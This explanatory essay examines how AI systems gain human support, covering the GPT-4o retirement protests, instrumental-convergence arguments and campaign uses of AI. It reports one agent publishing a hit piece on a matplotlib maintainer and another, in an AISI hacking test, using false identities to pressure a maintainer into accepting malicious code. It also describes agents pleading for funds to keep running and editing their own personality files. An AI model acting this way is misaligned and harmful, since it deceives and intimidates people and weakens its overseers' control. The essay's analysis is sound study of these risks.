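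Affection was one of several reasons for the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by calling it a friend or mourning it. About 13% described depending on it for work, such as running a creative business built around its style. About 6% did both, so roughly a third did at least one.

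These figures are proportions of posts, not of users, and the posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each. People who use a protest hashtag are likely to feel more strongly than those who don't. They also write such posts for an audience, which may encourage dramatic language.

Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to use language about grief and friendship. Lai suggests that being forced to switch turned private complaints into collective demands. The study can't establish this, because it shows only which ideas appeared together, and the strongest pattern is based on 31 posts.

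How people thought about their companions may also have directed their anger at OpenAI. When an earlier companion app called Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on another service. But many of GPT-4o's supporters believed their companions couldn't exist without that model. One wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For users who believed this, the only way to keep their companion was to press OpenAI to keep the model available.

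OpenAI also had commercial reasons to restore GPT-4o. The launch of GPT-5 had gone badly, with technical problems that made it seem "way dumber", in Altman's words. Bringing back an existing model was a quick way to calm customers, and OpenAI did so only for those who paid. The company says these users needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. People can also make such protests without feeling attached to an AI. A petition titled *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to cancel the planned retirement of a voice feature on 11 December 2026. Its main arguments are about choice, accessibility and professional use.

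The final retirement suggests the number of paying customers mattered more than how strongly they felt. People were still grieving in February 2026, but few used the model. Supporters dispute the 0.1% figure because free users couldn't select GPT-4o and ChatGPT often switched people away from it. By then, OpenAI had another reason to drop the model. According to IT Home, seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations.

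There is no evidence that GPT-4o organised any of this. AI agents have written to researchers asking for support, but GPT-4o's users ran the known campaign for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model planning it, because developers train models to please people, who grow fond of the most pleasing models and then defend them.

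That process can also influence later models. Protesters failed to keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI says that feedback from its users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and settings for warmth. These changes may matter more for AI influence than the loss of GPT-4o, because a company that makes each new model warmer could also create more people who will object to replacing it.

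### Does sympathy work on other decisions?

When a decision is about something other than the AI, the evidence suggests that facts persuade people more than rapport does, as the experiments on political persuasion found. In the four-week trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more likeable but no more helpful. Councillor Reyes may be fond of her assistant and still reject its advice on parking meters, because her fondness isn't evidence of what the meters will cost. But if the council is deciding whether to cancel the assistant, her fondness is a direct reason to vote no.

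Residents who are attached to a chatbot could also affect such a vote. Suppose 5,000 residents use the council's chatbot, and 1% of them care enough to ring a councillor when they hear it may be shut down. That would be 50 calls, more than many local issues attract, and nobody would have to recruit the callers. Residents who think the chatbot is a waste of money would have less reason to ring. Small groups that care a lot often have this advantage, and it would matter most in a close vote.

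Companies have also kept models for reasons that include sympathy. Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that many users loved the model and that the company is uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. In an interview about its retirement, the model expressed a wish to share its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and then published the model's essays.

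This is a more direct example than GPT-4o of a company acting on what a model said it wanted. But the model didn't have to overcome resistance. Anthropic had already decided to ask models about their preferences, a blog costs very little, and the model said it was at peace with being retired. Keeping old models available is more expensive, since the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models, and Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

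It is harder to say whether affection would lead people to fund an AI system. Users who wanted GPT-4o back in August 2025 had to pay for it, and some posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions when OpenAI retired it. This shows that some people will pay for an AI they like, but not that an investor or public body, which has to account for the money, would fund one out of sympathy.

The best evidence on restrictions is mixed. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which US adults read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion was sentient, meaning it could have feelings such as pleasure and pain, and others read that it wasn't. Everyone then rated how much they supported bans on developing advanced AI.

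| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | Increased it |
| 3 | 741 | Reduced it |
| 4 | 1,451 | No detectable effect |

Unlike the first experiment, the second described Corion's feelings. The description raised people's ratings of Corion's sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100, but it raised their agreement that fairness applies to AI by only about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. The researchers suggest that the results on bans may have differed because ChatGPT changed news coverage of AI between the experiments, or because people who imagine a machine with feelings also imagine it acting independently, which they find threatening.

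A belief that AI can feel could therefore lead people to protect it or to ban it, so an AI agent seeking lighter regulation couldn't rely on people's sympathy. However, participants only read about Corion, and people may be less willing to restrict an AI they have talked to for months.

### What if some sympathy is deserved?

Some philosophers think we can't be certain that AI systems have no feelings, which makes it harder to treat all of this as manipulation. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) examines sentientism, the view that a being matters morally if and only if it has experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, if we don't know whether an AI is conscious, we don't know whether it matters morally either.

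According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that humans have a duty to give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an imagined AI agent called Antony. Antony's design meets the conditions of a leading scientific theory of consciousness, so anyone who thinks the theory has a modest chance of being right should think there is a modest chance that Antony is conscious and has interests.

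Sceptics deny that systems built like today's models are sentient or likely to become so. On biological views of consciousness, no AI system could be conscious. But *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a survey in which around 20% of US adults said that sentient AI already exists. The paper also warns that giving AI systems rights, such as a right to continued existence, without careful distinctions could eventually endanger humanity.

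This uncertainty makes false appeals harder to dismiss. If Councillor Reyes were certain that an assistant had no feelings, she could ignore all its pleas. If there is a 5% chance that it has them, she might ignore a real plea by doing so. But giving way to every plea would give influence to any company that trains its assistant to beg.

The plea itself may not help her decide. Suppose an assistant with feelings would beg not to be switched off 90% of the time, and one without feelings would beg just as often, because it learned from human writing how people plead for their lives. By Bayes's rule, after hearing the plea:

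P(feelings | plea) = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.05

The plea doesn't change the probability that the assistant has feelings. If assistants without feelings begged only 30% of the time, the same calculation would give about 14%, so the plea would be some evidence of feelings. The companion apps suggest that it usually isn't. PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of farewells and Flourish to none, most likely because the companies designed their apps differently, not because one app would suffer if the user left and the other wouldn't.

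Better evidence would have to be harder for an operator to script. McClelland proposes checking whether an AI has internal states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. This wouldn't settle whether the AI is conscious, but it could identify systems that would feel nothing good or bad even if they were conscious. *Artificial Persons* describes a stricter proposal to build only systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not. That would remove the doubt that false appeals exploit, though it isn't obvious that anyone could tell which systems qualify.

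Organisations can also decide what they owe an AI before it pleads. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A model gains nothing under this rule by being charming or begging. By contrast, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available partly because users loved it, which rewards charm. Preserving weights also weakens the claim that switching a model off amounts to killing it, because the company can bring it back. Preservation would be a weaker answer to a model that objected to its work, or to a user who wanted to keep talking to the model.

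## Would an AI agent seek human support for aims of its own?

Apparently without being told to, AI agents have emailed strangers to ask for money, and one publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. These incidents are weak evidence that agents develop aims of their own, because where operators have described their set-ups, they had given the agent its aim or a limited budget. The main reason to expect agents to seek human support is a theoretical argument that predates these agents.

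### Why would allies help with almost any aim?

Suppose the meter company tells its agent to win the parking contract, and the council then proposes to ban AI agents from writing to councillors. Nobody told the agent to oppose the ban, but it can't argue for the contract if it can't write to councillors, so its plan might include persuading them to drop the ban. An agent promoting a new library would have the same reason to oppose the ban.

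Steve Omohundro made the general form of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They claim that very different final aims lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Applied to human support, the argument has six premises:

1. Some AI agents have aims that last beyond a single short task.
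2. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any lasting aim if it has more resources and nobody stops it.
3. People control the resources and can stop the agent.
4. Winning people over is a practical way to get resources and avoid being stopped.
5. Agents will act on this without anyone telling them to.
6. Rival AIs and wary people won't cancel the effect.

People clearly control the resources, since someone has to pay for the computers an agent runs on, but the claim about almost any lasting aim has an important exception. Omohundro wrote that these tendencies appear unless designers counteract them, and a developer could try to train a model to leave decisions about its own future to people. Such an agent would gain nothing by lobbying to stay switched on. In an interview, Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with being retired. Successful training of this kind might produce such a statement,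 but the statement is limited evidence of how the model would act during a long task.

### Do agents' aims last long enough?

Winning allies takes time, so it helps an agent only if enough work remains afterwards to make up for that time. Suppose winning over an official takes an agent 3 days and makes each later day's work 20% more productive. An agent with 10 days in total would get 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 days' worth of work done, less than the 10 it would manage by ignoring the official. An agent with 100 days would get 97 × 1.2 = 116.4 days' worth done. Winning over the official gets more work done only if the agent has more than 18 days in total. Most everyday uses of AI, such as summarising a document, end long before that.

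A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone gives it a memory. Operators do this by saving files that the agent reads at the start of each session. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, stores a description of the agent's personality in one of these files, SOUL.md. The default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," which the software developer Scott Shambaugh quotes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

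Agents can therefore hold aims across sessions, in the sense that the same written instructions guide them for weeks. A person usually writes the original instructions and can delete them. But an agent that rewrites its own file could end up with aims its operator never chose, and an operator who rarely reads the file might not notice.

### How capable would an agent need to be?

An agent that can persuade people to act for it has less need to act itself. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether AI could take over through persuasion without having general intelligence or being an agent. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) considered whether dangerously persuasive AI might arrive before AI that could plan strategically against people. Both treat persuasion as a way to gain influence with little other ability.

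Both essays are cautious, and neither is mainly about an agent recruiting supporters for itself. Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true. Barnes came to think her essay had focused too much on which kind of AI would arrive first, and that the bigger danger might be people making AI safe in a narrow sense without understanding enough philosophy to handle its persuasive abilities well.

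So far, Kokotajlo's forecast looks more accurate about the effects of AI persuasion than about the pace of progress. AI now out-persuades expert debaters in text, which is hard to call slow progress after six years, but it has had little measurable effect outside experiments.

An online essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that an AI wouldn't need to persuade society because it could target the leader of an AI company, who probably already expects AI to turn out well and is fond of the systems the company has built. The mathematics of pivotal members supports concentrating on one powerful person. But that person may be hard to win over. The opinion shifts in the persuasion experiments mostly faded, and an executive who handed control to an AI would have to explain the decision to a board.

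Support can also arise without an agent organising it, as when users protested against the loss of GPT-4o. And AI agents can win votes from each other in games. So winning people over seems practical in some cases, but it is harder to establish whether agents will try it without instructions.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

On 10 February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. The change replaced one operation with a faster equivalent in three places. In the agent's test, this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

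Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code, to limit the work that falls on its volunteers. This task was also a teaching exercise. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer describing it for beginners than the change itself would have taken.

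The agent looked through his past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. It then linked to the post under the closed proposal and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted by Willison, 2026, a programmer who writes about AI).

A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), presents the refusal as discrimination. The agent complained that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but not its own 36% speed-up. The next steps it listed included possibly appealing to the other maintainers and recording future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights". By appealing to the other maintainers, the agent would have been seeking allies who could overrule Shambaugh. The case for contributor rights would have needed much wider support and would also have helped other coding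 agents.

The campaign failed, and the agent soon apologised. In a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it wrote that it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating. The maintainers never accepted the code. They would have turned it down anyway, because after further discussion they decided that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the particular machine.

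Readers reacted differently depending on where they found the story. On the page for the proposed change, where they could see both sides, the agent's comment received 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, according to Longterm Wiki. But Shambaugh estimated, without a systematic count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This difference is what one would expect if a one-sided account works best on people who haven't heard the other side. The agent gained nothing from these supporters, because they had no say over what went into matplotlib.

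### Did the agent choose to attack him?

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". In an account that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. The operator usually sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and said they responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* also quotes an apology to Shambaugh, but the operator didn't explain why the agent kept running after the attack.

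The operator also released the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions for the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech, not stand down when it was right, and not "be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed.

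Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours into that stretch. It also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could.

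This is good evidence that a person didn't do all the work by hand, but much weaker evidence about who had the idea, because an operator can type an instruction in a few seconds. No record of the operator's messages is available. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that it is trivial to prompt one to do such things.

Even if Shambaugh's most likely explanation is right, the agent was pursuing its operator's aim of getting code into scientific software. Its own contribution was the decision to attack the reputation of someone whose approval it needed, which was a poor way to win support. An agent calculating how to get its code accepted would probably have asked politely what else it could work on. The post reads more like an imitation of people's angry responses to rejection online, which appear often in language models' training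 data.

### False supporters for an assigned task

In July 2026, an agent went further while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agent's instructions hadn't mentioned deceiving anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its assigned task.

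AISI ran the test 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, most of them as part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the actions are far from independent.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off some safety filters, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that the people were real, or how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

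People had again set the aim, but this is stronger evidence than the matplotlib case because the pressure served the aim directly. An agent facing a human gatekeeper tried to manufacture human support, which is astroturfing on a very small scale, without anyone suggesting it. If an agent ever had lasting aims of its own, there is no obvious reason why it would use such methods only for the aims people gave it.

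### Emails asking for conversation and money

Other agents have written to people who might be sympathetic. In late February 2026, an agent running on Claude Sonnet sent an email headed "A note from an unusual reader" to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge. The agent asked about his paper on AI minds and wrote that his work addressed questions it "actually" faced.

Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* identifies the operator as Alexander Yue, a Stanford student who wrote the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it a memory, access to the web and limited credit, then told it to decide "what it wants to do" and "who it will become". The agent noted its limited resources, began reading philosophy papers, and emailed Shevlin and two researchers at AI companies. Shevlin replied, but the agent couldn't read his answer, perhaps because of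 an error.

Yue didn't tell the agent to contact anyone. But the agent had been told to decide who it would become, and it depended on credit that would run out. These are obvious cues to write about identity and its own end. Shevlin doesn't treat the email as evidence of consciousness. He points out that models learn from human writing, which often discusses consciousness.

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent asked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has worked on philanthropy, to help pay to keep it running. It told him that he had "thought carefully about AI welfare economics" and added, "The numbers are what they are." Another agent, called Isabella Cognita and running on Claude Opus 5, emailed Cameron Berg to offer help with his research. Berg runs a non-profit that studies AI consciousness, and he says he has had "quite a few" emails like it.

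Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* and Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* describe these cases, drawing on a report in the New York Times. Neither article identifies who ran the agents that wrote to Ord and Berg or what instructions the agents had. This matters most for Ord's email, which would be much weaker evidence that the agent had aims of its own if an operator had told it to raise money. Willison explains that the non-profit behind a project called AI Village gave four agents that kind of goal, to collect as much as they could for charity. Agents in the same project later sent unwanted thank-you notes to well-known programmers.

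Some appeals for money come from agents on iLands, a platform designed to make them need it. Each agent has a memory, a workspace and a budget of tokens that pays for its computing. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails from iLands agents in six weeks. One agent, called Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic".

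When an iLands agent runs out of tokens, the platform pauses it but keeps its memory, and it can continue once someone tops up its budget, according to SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*. The word "survival" therefore overstates the danger. The platform's designers chose to make agents pay for their own running, which gave them a reason to ask for money when they are short of tokens.

These agents have had little success. Yun reported no orders in 26 days. Another agent, Pip, was about 12 days old and had enough tokens for roughly two and a half months when it wrote to Shevlin to say it wanted paid work, not help. He paid it $50 for a two-page text about its life so far and how it saw itself, though he may have paid more for the novelty than because Pip needed the money.

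### Would rivals and wary people cancel the effect?

Suppose the meter company and a competitor both have agents lobbying the council. Their efforts over the contract would partly offset each other. But both agents would lose if the council banned AI agents from writing to councillors, so both would have reason to oppose a ban. Competition between AIs therefore protects better in disputes between their operators than in decisions about what AI agents may do.

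Agents can also cooperate without anyone arranging it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the board to communicate while searching the web as part of a task. In the UK hacking test, AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. But the agents in both incidents had similar tasks and little reason to compete, so agents working for rival companies might behave differently.

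How much human wariness helps depends on what the agent needs. If it needs money, it can write to thousands of people and ignore everyone who refuses. Suppose each email costs 2 cents and one recipient in 1,000 pays $50. A thousand emails would then cost $20 and bring in $50, even though 999 people refused. But if the agent needs a particular person's approval, a single refusal can stop it, as happened in both coding cases. Councillor Reyes's scepticism therefore protects the parking contract much better than it protects residents from appeals for money.

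Even then, someone has to be paying attention. AISI says that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented harm in several of its cases.

### How much can a few cases show?

Unless several operators are lying, the incidents show that agents sometimes seek people's help or put pressure on them without being specifically told to. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has counted the agents that could have written to a stranger and didn't. If 100,000 agents can send email and 1 in 1,000 asks a stranger for help, people will receive 100 appeals. They would receive the same number, and the news coverage would look the same, if there were only 200 such agents and half of them asked.

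Publicity can also produce more cases. Fast Company reports that after Shevlin posted about his first email, other agents that had seen the post wrote to him with more questions. The UK hacking test does give a rate, 10 out of 122 runs, but only for one difficult task with some safety filters off.

The agent's motive is just as uncertain, because the email to Ord could read much the same whether the agent was following an order to raise money, imitating human appeals or trying to fund some other aim.

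Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling agents "rogue" treats software as if it were human and obscures more important issues. This is a good reason not to take phrases like Yun's "survival mechanic" as reports of what an agent feels. But the theoretical argument doesn't depend on feelings. A chess program protects its queen because this helps it win, whether or not it cares about the queen, and an agent could protect its funding in the same way.

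Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy interests safety researchers but makes little difference to everyone else, since the attack on him was easy to produce and hard to trace however autonomous the agent was. That seems right for the person under attack, but the degree of autonomy matters more for predicting what other agents will do, because an operator's order affects the agents that operator runs, while a habit learned in training could appear in every copy of the model.

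## How could AI influence reach voters, lawmakers and regulators?

AI agents acting without clear instructions have won little human support so far. People who use AI to influence politics have more money, better contact lists and clearer aims than these agents. In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns had AI agents text voters, but so few people replied that the agents probably changed few votes. Organised comment campaigns may have more effect, because officials often hear from so few people that a few hundred emails can look like a public outcry. But in the best-known case, nobody has established that AI wrote the emails or that the emails changed the result.

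### How do campaigns text voters with AI?

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". His campaign used it anyway because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. A campaign like his gives an AI agent approved material about the candidate and instructions for talking with voters. The agent can hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about and, for some campaigns, tries to change their minds.

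A person almost always writes and sends the first text to a voter, and the AI agent takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Convos, which sells this service, advises campaigns to have the bot say a sentence, introduce itself and ask a question. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about 50 by July 2026. The total number of campaigns using such agents is unknown, partly because candidates prefer not to talk about using them.

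AI callers have contacted voters since at least December 2023, when Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania, began using one named Ashley. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) reported that in a test, Ashley described Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information once the conversation went off topic.

Campaigns may gain more from the records of these agents' conversations with voters than from what the agents tell voters. *Forget Deepfakes* (Jackson and Martin, 2024) explains that Ashley's operators could transcribe every call and have AI condense the transcripts into a short list of voters' concerns. But people who chat with a campaign's bot aren't a representative sample, so a candidate who treated their concerns as everyone's could be badly misled.

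### How many votes could the texts move?

Only about 1.2% of one firm's 3 million texts led to a conversation. Even if each conversation shifted opinion by 10 points, the average shift among everyone texted would be just 0.12 points, assuming every text went to a different person. If each person received three texts, 3.5% of the million recipients had a conversation, and the average shift would be 0.35 points. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which also sells AI texting, told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond. If every response led to a full conversation with the same effect, the average shift would be 0.5 to 1 point.

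Santalucia says only 10% to 20% of the people who engage exchange ten or more texts. If only those people shift by 10 points, the average shift falls to between 0.05 and 0.2 points.

Other assumptions also make 0.12 seem too high. People who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate, or may be writing to complain. Text messages are short, and the AI that beat expert debaters lost its advantage when it had to write less. And most of the effect of a conversation in early October would be gone by election day if, as in the American election experiment, only a third of it lasts a month.

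Suppose a congressional campaign texts 100,000 voters and has 1,200 conversations. In the American experiment, about one person in 25 switched to the chatbot's candidate. At that rate, 48 voters would switch, changing the margin by 96 votes. For a little-known candidate, the rate might be closer to one in 10, as in Canada and Poland, which would change the margin by 240. Either change could decide a very close race, but few races are that close.

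Reminding supporters to vote might work better than converting opponents. In the petition experiments, AI increased signing mainly among people who already agreed with the cause. Jessica Alter, whose group helps Democratic campaigns with technology, told KERA News that texting can still raise turnout.

### Do people mind hearing from a chatbot?

People think less of political outreach when an AI does it, though they say they are just as willing to take part. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each participant named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that opposed their view. The study randomly varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

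The table shows how far each change moved average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Answer | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
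| Outreach threatens my freedom to decide | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Would avoid campaigns in future | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Think worse of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In the top row, only the last figure is clearly different from zero. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to find a persuasive AI especially objectionable, but the penalties for using an AI and for trying to persuade didn't reinforce each other. In the UK, using an AI made less difference on several measures when the outreach was already persuasive.

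These results suggest a drawback that calculations of reach leave out. Only people who have a conversation with the bot can be persuaded by it, but anyone who notices that the sender is a bot may think worse of the campaign. Half a point on a 7-point scale is about 8% of its range, or 8 points on a 100-point scale. Very roughly, a campaign that gained 10 points from each of 1,200 people would lose as much goodwill as it gained if about 1,500 others noticed the bot and each rated the campaign 8 points lower.

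That comparison is only rough, because an opinion of an organisation isn't a vote. The participants also read a description of outreach rather than talking to a chatbot, and the outreach came from people they disagreed with. A campaign's own supporters might mind it less.

### What does a letter tell an official?

Officials rarely know what the public thinks about a minor decision, so they infer it from letters, comments and the people who turn up at meetings. A letter is useful evidence partly because it takes effort. If 50 residents each spend an evening writing to their councillor about parking meters, many others probably care about the meters too. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that AI could reduce this effort to zero and leave officials unable to tell what matters to people (*Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from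 AI*).

Suppose Councillor Reyes thinks there is a 20% chance that most residents strongly oppose the meters. If they do, she has a 90% chance of receiving 50 letters. If they don't, she has only a 5% chance, because few people would bother to write. By Bayes's rule, after 50 letters arrive:

P(strong opposition | 50 letters) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82

Now suppose that a competitor of the meter company can cheaply produce 50 convincing letters, so the official has a 60% chance of receiving them even when most residents don't mind the meters. The same calculation gives a 27% chance that most residents object. The letters have become weak evidence, so residents who wrote their own have also lost most of their influence.

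Well before ChatGPT, language models could write letters that passed as a constituent's. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to roughly 7,200 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. On three issues, the response rates for the two kinds of email did not differ significantly. On the other three, the response rate for the AI-written emails was lower, but only by about two percentage points.

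The experiment suggests that legislators' offices couldn't reliably screen out AI-written emails by reading them, and newer models write much better than GPT-3 did. It doesn't show that the emails would have changed a vote, because replying takes an office very little effort.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-known comment campaign of this kind concerned two rules to move homes from gas heating to electric. The board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, considered them in June 2025. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) explains that manufacturers would have had targets for zero-emission furnaces and water heaters, starting at 30% of sales in 2027 and rising to 90% by 2036. They would have paid a surcharge on gas appliances sold beyond the limits these targets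 set. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

Southern California's air board received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed pollution rules before it voted to reject them. Most items on the board's agenda attract no more than a handful of comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, organised the campaign through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

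CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% of them sent an email. The campaign may have produced those emails without changing anyone's mind, by finding people who already disliked the rules and making it easy for them to say so.

It isn't clear that AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that it didn't, although he said other campaigns were using CiviClick's AI writing tool. The district found the emails' language and metadata suspicious, but Planning Magazine reports that the district never definitively concluded that AI had generated them.

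It is also unclear whether the named senders agreed. The district wrote to 172 of them. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that those three had forgotten, and CiviClick denies sending anything without consent. According to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four said they hadn't sent the emails.

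Five answers are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails lacked consent. Even if the five people were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because someone who learns that their name was used without consent has more reason to answer than someone who remembers sending the email. The denials are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show that all 20,000 emails were fake.

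### Did the emails change the vote?

South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121* records that the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The rules would have passed if two of the seven had voted the other way, so the emails could have decided the outcome by swaying only two people.

Canary Media reports that Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". But as a consultant, he benefits if future clients believe his methods work. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Their account is better evidence, though they were judging other people's motives.

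The board also faced pressure from other sources. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a US attorney had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about costs. Klink himself says that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. One member who voted no, Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025)).

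A politician might give that reason whatever had changed his mind. Still, all these pressures pushed in the same direction, and members who already opposed the rules may have found the emails a convenient justification. The emails could well have mattered in such a close vote, but the evidence doesn't establish the headline claim that they swayed it.

### Is this new?

People faked public comments on a large scale before AI could write them well. In 2017, the US communications regulator received 22 million comments on its internet rules, and investigators later found that about 18 million were fake. One college student submitted millions of them.

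AI makes the comments harder to recognise as part of one campaign. Officials can easily spot copies of a form letter, but letters that AI has worded differently look as if different people wrote them. According to QOSHE, CiviClick says it produces such letters with people's consent. The platform asks people how a measure would affect them, such as what a tax rise would do to their budget, and turns their answers into a personal email. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

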